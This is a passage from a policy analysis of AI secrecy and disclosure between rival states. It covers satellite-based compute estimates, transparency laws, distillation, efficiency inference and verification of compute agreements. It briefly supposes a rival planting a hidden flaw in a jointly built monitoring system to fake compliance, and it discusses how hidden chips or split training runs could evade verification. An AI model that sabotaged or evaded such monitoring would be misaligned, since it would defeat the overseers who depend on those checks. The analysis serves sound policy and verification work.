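A government can rarely be sure what is new to a rival, because rivals conceal what they have learned. It may give away a real secret because it assumes the rival already knows it, or hold back a fact it could safely have shared to reassure the rival because it wrongly thinks the fact is new. Even publishing something a rival has already stolen can help the rival, because a spy's report might be mistaken or planted, and a matching official publication removes that doubt.

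Most technical secrets also lose their value as other people work them out. One rough measure of how fast this happens is how long the best closed models stay ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. It rises to six months under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

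The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

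Cloutier and colleagues think that secrets are losing their value faster. By their count, the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation. An open model took eight and a half months to catch up with o1, but only 4.8 months to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. However, another took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and their data cover only three generations. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1, which looks more like a steady lag than a shrinking one.

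A secret method behind a released model probably gives its owner an advantage for about half a year. This estimate is approximate because it measures how long rivals take to match the model's capability, which they may do by a different method without ever learning the original one. The estimate is also of little use for methods that a laboratory uses only in models it keeps to itself, since outsiders have no product to study and may not know there is anything to look for.

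Copying also has limits for a rival that is short of chips, and Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be moving ahead in the meantime. The leader can also copy a better method published by a laboratory with less compute, and apply it with ten times the hardware. A leaked method is therefore a greater threat to a lead of a few months than to a large advantage in chips.

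Other facts keep their value for much longer. A data centre stays where it is, and a thief can exploit a weakness in its security until someone fixes it. Old data can even become more revealing, because a rival may, as Daley warns, store what it receives and analyse it again with better tools. A government therefore has to consider what someone might infer several years from now from the figures it releases today.

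### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could safely do together. Joint research involves disclosing a lot, and they identify four risks.

Joint research with a rival might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, since some techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. It might also help the rival more than it helps the state, or expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, two governments that wanted to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to their digital infrastructure would have to discuss how that infrastructure works. Cooperation might also give the rival a chance to do harm. The rival could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built monitoring system and later use it to fake compliance.

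A government that thinks only about its lead tends to overlook the danger of advancing capabilities for everyone. If two states exchange equally useful methods, the gap between them stays the same, but both get closer to building the kind of AI that made them afraid of each other.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be fairly safe because confirming a claim reveals less than investigating freely. For example, an inspector checking whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset needs only a yes or a no, but asking what data the company used may reveal a great deal. Infrastructure such as a shared computing cluster is riskier because it has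 many uses besides safety research, and evaluations are riskier because they may involve sensitive knowledge or privileged access to models.

These are specialists' judgements, unsupported by measurements. They also cover only half of the problem, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of each kind of cooperation to later research.

### Rating a disclosure

A government deciding what to reveal has to consider both how much a fact would reassure other states and how much it would help a rival catch up or attack. It can rate every fact separately on the two.

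| Rating | Reassurance | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A racing program could easily show the same thing, or the rival cannot check it. | The rival knows it, will soon find it out, or can do little with it. |
| Medium | A racing program would have some trouble showing it, but might hide work elsewhere or speed up again unseen. | It saves the rival some months of work, or reveals something useful in combination with other facts. |
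| High | A racing program could hardly show it, and the rival can check it in time to act. | The rival can use it at once to improve its own models, or to plan a theft or an attack. |

A fact's leak rating should be based on the most dangerous of the four routes, because an average would hide the danger. The layout of a data centre's cooling system therefore deserves a high rating. On the other scale, a fact that would alarm the rival rates low, even if the rival can easily check it.

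By these standards, the sentence about reactor poisoning offered no reassurance, since it revealed nothing about American intentions. Its leak was medium because it warned reactor builders of a problem that had surprised the Americans but did not tell them how to solve it. Groves should have left it out from the start and, once it was in print, left it alone.

Most facts that a state might reveal about an AI program offer some reassurance, so the government also has to decide how much detail to give, when to give it, who receives it and how the recipient can check it. Publishing a fact tells everyone, including criminals and smaller states that may not already know it, while a confidential message to one government does not. Access to a laboratory's training records might greatly reassure a rival but also greatly help it, because inspectors could see what the laboratory was doing and how.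 If the two governments agreed on an inspector who would examine the records and report only whether any training run had exceeded a set limit, the rival would keep much of the reassurance and learn far less about the methods.

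## What commercial AI already reveals to foreign governments

To judge how much a leak matters, a government has to work out what its rival already knows. Much of that knowledge comes from the ordinary business of AI companies, which put up enormous buildings in plain view, file documents with regulators and investors, and sell access to their models. Small private groups turn this information into useful estimates. An intelligence service with its own satellites, intercepts and agents should do at least as well, so the private estimates are a minimum for what a competent rival knows.

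### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. It started with 13 American sites, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put at about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and about 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That share is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78% in November.

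Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers use a photograph to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. They begin with news reports, company announcements and social media, which may narrow a site down only to a county. Then they search satellite images for freshly cleared land. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised Amazon's buildings by their resemblance to one already found in Indiana. An AI data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, but it also has cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

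The cooling units are the most informative part. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat shows how much power the chips can draw. In images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, the researchers can count the fans on each unit. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

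IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the same building states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 MW.

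The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment. For many servers, that is 1.74 times the chip's own power, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts, and a building with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 57,000 of them. The researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what its owner was buying about three months earlier. They convert the total to H100-equivalents by dividing the site's 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the number one H100 can perform. They also estimate cost from power, at about $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networks.

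Epoch AI says that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its cooling model produced estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, though the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Estimates can be badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

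Several independent sources make an estimate more reliable. For the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power each building uses, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Much of this evidence comes from filings required by American law. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and local governments often post the applications online, where foreign analysts can read them. An application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

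### Reading Huawei's data centre from outside

Chinese sites have fewer public permits, but outsiders can still learn a lot about them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for an estimated 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, the capacity of a substation (304 MW) and of backup generators (230 MW), both within about 20% of the estimate.

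Cottier and Bye also worked out which buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which can appear when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades turn in between. These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of the first to June 2025 or earlier, the second to May 2026 and the third to August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December, because a local government announced in September that the building had completed its acceptance filing.

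Photographs don't show what is inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills them with its own chips about four months after the chips are sold. They estimated that the campus holds 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about as well as 0.76 of an H100, so their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, a much wider range than the usual error in estimating power, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from guessing which chips are inside.

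Even so, the main finding is fairly safe. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. At the top of the interval, Horinger would still have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

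This could somewhat reassure an American government that feared a secret Chinese surge, and Beijing did not have to disclose anything. The reassurance is limited because a search can miss sites, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a great deal of compute. Bigger Chinese sites are also coming. In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) describe a campus planned for 800 MW, whose first 120 MW took less than a year to build. They toured it in September as foreign analysts, which suggests that its owners did not consider it very secret.

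### Checking announcements against pictures

Satellite images can also show whether a company's public statements are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the developer Khazna's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, which is consistent with the images. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a reader of the press release would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

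A state that understated or exaggerated its data center construction would run a real risk of being caught, so honest statements about construction can provide some reassurance. Images have also exposed conduct a company had not announced. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permits for 15. A satellite image from October showed only 12.

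The Federation of American Scientists finds that images are more useful for following construction than for watching a finished site. Little changes outside a completed data centre, and cars in the car park mainly show that staff have come to work. The Federation is also cautious about capacity estimates, which for the Memphis site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The moving fans at Horinger are slightly more informative than parked cars because they show that the chips are busy, but they don't show what the chips are computing.

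### Estimating a country's total

Outsiders know much less about China's total compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two estimates. One analyst at the newsletter added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who did not know that number estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million.

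The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second analyst's total depends on an uncertain assumption. The analyst could identify a need for only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then scaled that up by assuming that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The analyst's own range for that share was 10% to 30%, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

Other figures are further apart. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This includes about a million that Chinese users rent through foreign cloud services, which no satellite image of China would show. Trivium China (2026) reports that Chinese state media put Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277 exaflops, or about 17% of the national total. That implies a national total of about 1,630 exaflops,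 equal to roughly 0.8 million H100s if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones. Some of these differences may be due to timing, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. But a rival that relied on these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What companies put in writing

Companies that sell shares have to explain their results to investors, and foreign governments can learn from what they disclose. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that it had sold no H20s in China during the previous quarter and about $650 million worth elsewhere. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China under American export limits. Anyone following the trade could see that legal sales there had stopped, though such accounts don't include smuggled chips. Suppliers also disclose useful details, as when Crusoe, one of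 the companies behind the Abilene data centre, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in an annual report.

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report that mostly describes tests and safeguards and generally contains much less about how they built the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose overall. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information on the other six. The companies could discuss their scores before publication.

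Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The score fell partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it published neither. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

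Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. OpenAI, Google, and four others earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The index also covers subjects such as labour practices and copyright, so a foreign service may still learn a lot from a company with a low score. But companies hide information about their training data and compute because competitors want it, and this keeps it from foreign governments too.

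### What the law makes public

New laws require companies to disclose more, but much of this information goes only to regulators. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. A foreign reader can usually infer from the list that a model passed the threshold, but not by how much. Developers must record the exact amount of compute, the length of training and the main design choices in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request but must keep confidential.

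California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its strictest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state.

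A foreign government would probably learn more from the summaries of internal risks than from anything SB 53 makes public, because the summaries can concern models that nobody outside the company has seen. This makes the regulator's office a target for spies, and a state agency may be easier to break into than an AI laboratory. Documents that only a regulator sees don't reassure a rival unless the rival steals them or the regulator shares their contents.

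### What customers can work out

Anyone who uses a model can measure how fast it answers, which gives a clue to its size. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Eight H100s running a model together can read about 26.8 trillion bytes a second, so if one customer receives 100 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 268 billion bytes per token. If each weight takes one byte, the model uses no more than 268 billion weights for each token.

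This limit is rough, and it will be wrong if the company uses more or faster chips than the analyst assumed. Companies can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes the large one seem smaller than it is. And many models use only some of their weights for each token, so the full model may be several times larger than the limit suggests. Prices are a weaker clue, because they put a ceiling on running costs only if the company isn't selling at a loss.

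A model's outputs are more useful to a rival, because it can train its own models on them by distillation. The rival needs only a customer's access, and it can spread its questions over many accounts to avoid notice. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. ServerNews reports that China rejected the claim that its developers were distilling "aggressively and maliciously". *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy also rejected as entirely unfounded the claims that Moonshot AI had used distillation attacks and had trained partly on restricted American chips in other countries. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because much of the evidence is probably in American companies' records of who asked their models what.

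It's also hard to say how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and Heffernan says the institute attributes the difference to distillation. But Chinese developers could also have closed part of the gap with better methods of their own, and the result would look much the same from outside, so the institute's figure is a plausible upper limit on the effect of distillation. Even if the effect were much smaller, selling a model would give away more than most official disclosures would.

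### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

Chinese and American AI products reveal different things. The leading Chinese companies often release open-weight models, while the leading American ones mostly sell access to closed models.

| What a foreign government wants to know | From an open-weight Chinese model | From a closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | Exact, from the files | Rough limits, from speed and price |
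| Abilities | Any test, in private and without limit | Tests that the company allows and can watch |
| Abilities without safeguards | Testers can strip out many safeguards and measure them | Mostly hidden |
| Training compute | A good estimate, if the developer says how much data it used | A rough guess |
| Training data and methods | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes, usually less |

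A standard rule puts training compute at about six operations per weight in use per token of training data. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the model. No one can do the same calculation for a company that publishes neither number.

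American officials can therefore judge China's released models with some confidence. CAISI's estimates of how far DeepSeek and Z.ai trail the frontier come from tests of this kind. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Chinese officials who test an American product see only the version on sale. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company has blocked it from helping.

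DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights but say little about the data and work behind their models, so they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index, both below average. China also reveals less through the permits and company statements that accompany a new data centre, which is where the United States reveals most. Washington therefore knows more about China's released models than about its data centres. Beijing knows American data centres better than American models, and its uncertainty is probably more dangerous because it concerns what the leading country's AI can do.

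### What stays hidden

Neither government can tell from outside what most of the other's chips are doing. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it each company uses. Cooling doesn't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because they need it for both.

Outsiders' knowledge of how AI companies divide their compute tends to come from leaks and unnamed sources. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for running models but not for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computing infrastructure in detail. A company can change its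 plans and move chips to another task without altering anything a satellite could photograph.

ChinaTalk estimates that identifiable work requires about 558,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Most of the other 2.2 million are probably in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. But an American official who already feared a secret project could suspect that some of them were training a model for it, and nothing visible from outside would prove the official wrong.

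Outsiders can see even less of unreleased models. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling a version of it, or may never sell it. During that time, outsiders can judge the company's progress only from its older products. A rival would worry most about this period if the model is helping to design its successor.

Commercial AI reveals least about training methods. Downloaded weights show the result of training but not which data the developer chose, what it tried first or why it changed its approach. A foreign government may not learn of a better method until a product appears or someone who worked on the method talks about it.

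## Computing capacity and the size of training runs

Foreign analysts can already estimate a country's compute to within about a factor of two, but they know little about its training methods. A state could therefore publish figures about its compute at fairly little risk, as long as they revealed nothing about how well it uses its chips. Whether they do depends largely on how detailed they are. From coarse to fine, a state could publish:

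- its national total of AI chips
- the capacity of each site
- the size of its largest training run, without saying which model came out of it
- the compute it used to train a named model

Some figures like these are already public. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that a Chinese state project aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, where an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The target is for operations on 32-bit numbers, so a rival can't compare it directly with a total in H100-equivalents.

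OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the later figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Press reports of the company's spending on cloud computing lead to a similar estimate.

### Turning a chip count into a limit

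The size of a training run is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

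100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

A chip total reassures a rival because it limits how large a training run can be. Suppose the rival believes that a decisive advantage would take a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. A state with only these 100,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete it. The rival might distrust the assumptions behind that estimate and assume instead that every chip runs at full speed for a whole year, using 8-bit numbers to double the pace. The limit would then be about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still less than the run requires.

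Publishing a state's total computing capacity reassures a rival only if the total is small. The estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China would allow a 90-day run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every chip took part. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. An accurate American total would confirm that the United States could do a training run several times larger than China could. Beijing would learn little if it already believed this, and would be alarmed if it had underestimated American capacity. Publishing a total is therefore more useful to the state with fewer chips, although a rival is more likely to fear the state with more.

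### How a compute figure reveals a state's methods

Suppose a rival, using its own methods, would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain level of capability, and the state publishes that it reached it with 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival now knows that the state's methods are about three times as efficient as its own. It doesn't know what those methods are, but it has reason to spend more on research or espionage to find them.

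The rival can also convert the difference into time:

lead in years = log(efficiency advantage) / log(yearly improvement in efficiency).

A threefold efficiency advantage is a lead of one year if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about seven months if it improves sixfold (log 3 / log 6 ≈ 0.61 years). A rival with spare chips could match that advantage without the research by using three times as much compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threefold increase is roughly eight months of growth at that rate.

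Researchers use the same reasoning to measure progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results of many tests into one capability score, *C*, and relate it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used a single recipe within each family. Anyone who has *k* can calculate *b*, which the developer wants to hide, from a model's compute and capability together, but not from either alone.

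In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made a similar calculation for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. By their estimate, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from how training compute is counted, because its Phi models learned from synthetic data and the usual count leaves out the larger models that produce such data.

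Efficiency also varied widely within companies. With release date and developer held constant, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A rival that inferred a threefold advantage from a single model could therefore easily be wrong. A series of models would give it a more reliable estimate, because their peculiarities would partly cancel out.

### How fast efficiency improves

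Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold, but their results range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because the Llama families give different values of *k*.

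The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and the size of the model fixed, and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and finds a threefold gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to match an existing capability.

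| Source | Improvement in a year | Lead from a threefold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 28 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 3 months |

MIRI measures the situation of a rival trying to match a model it has already seen, so the true lead may be towards the short end of the range. But methods like MIRI's fit lines through a few models, and Epoch AI points out that such fits have occasionally produced absurd rates, including 30,000-fold a year.

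The rate is uncertain partly because researchers need the compute, capability and release date of many models to estimate it, and companies often withhold the compute. A state that published its compute would help rivals measure its efficiency and work out how many months of progress that efficiency represented.

The rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier study put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be only about twentyfold at very small scales. Most of the measured gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with compute. Epoch AI finds this plausible but warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³.

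If the pattern holds for today's largest models, a rival short of chips would gain less from a leaked method, and a limit on chips would be more reassuring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But it suggests that developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

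### Figures to keep apart

A state should not reveal both a recent model's capability and the compute used to train it. If the model is on sale, anyone can test its capability, so publishing the compute would reveal both. If the model is still secret, the state can publish one or the other. It might report a test score to show that the model is no better than those already on the market, but it should then withhold the compute.

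A state can also reveal compute by accident. If it has published the capacity of a site and later mentions that a model trained there for 90 days, a rival can estimate the compute used by guessing the utilisation. A rival can also calculate it from the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, as was possible for DeepSeek-V3. If the state publishes a figure for its largest run without naming the model, and its companies release only one major new model in the following months, a rival can guess that the figure belongs to that model.

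### What a limit on chips leaves out

A chip total becomes less reassuring as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, the state with 100,000 chips can next year train a model that would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that want to limit training runs would have to keep lowering the limit, and limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model. Compute still matters a great deal at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to it, but their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

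Some governments fear that AI will soon improve itself without needing more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models a program in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Progress never keeps accelerating in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it does in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. If the model is right, a rival with this fear would most want to know how fast efficiency is improving in the state's program, which is one of the facts a laboratory would be least willing to disclose.

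A determined government could also divert some chips to training from other uses, such as recommending posts on social media. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest served those other uses.

A limit on the largest training run would not cover other work that worries rivals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. A state could truthfully report that no run had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP while using many times that much compute on experiments. It could also use its chips to run AI researchers, which involves no large training run and is the use that matters in Tadepalli's model.

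A run can also be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A rival should therefore base its limit on the national total, even if no single site looks big enough to be dangerous.

The most serious gap is undeclared chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Trade records contain some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

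In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to put an upper limit on what a state could hide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in their worldwide total (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They expect satellites to find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents unless the owner conceals them, in which case they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. In 90 days, a site with 10,000 could complete a larger training run than GPT-4's, and one with 100,000 could match the entire declared capacity of the state in the example.

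### What inspectors could check, and what they would see

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six would track chips as factories produce them. Four limit the size of training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The state with 100,000 chips would exceed the strictest limit in seven hours and the loosest in about 290 days. Its chip total would therefore be strong evidence that it had kept to the loosest limit, but inspectors would have to know at all times what the chips were doing to verify the strictest.

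New chips are the easiest to count because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips already in use are harder to count because someone has to find them first. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

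Inspectors could start counting declared chips at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit each data centre and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. The visits would also show them the building's layout and defences. A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the delay shows how far away it can be. This might reveal only a general location, which would be of little use to a saboteur. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among the measures that governments could introduce within about a year. The measures are meant for American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor international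 agreements.

Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Under a system called compute accounting, each data centre would keep a record of its jobs, and inspectors would confirm that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. To test the records, inspectors might rerun some of the jobs, which would require the original code and data. These contain the methods a state most wants to protect, so inspectors would have to rerun the jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, and no such data centre exists yet.

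*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The sources that rely on people could be ready soonest, though it's unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs of training are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

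### Which compute figures to publish

On the two scales for rating a disclosure, the four figures come out as follows.

| Disclosure | Reassurance | Leak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total of AI chips | Medium | Low | Publish it and invite checks |
| Capacity of each site | Medium | High | Show it only to inspectors |
| Size of the largest run | Low | Medium | Publish an upper limit, without details |
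| Compute of a named model | Low | Medium | Withhold it while the model is recent |

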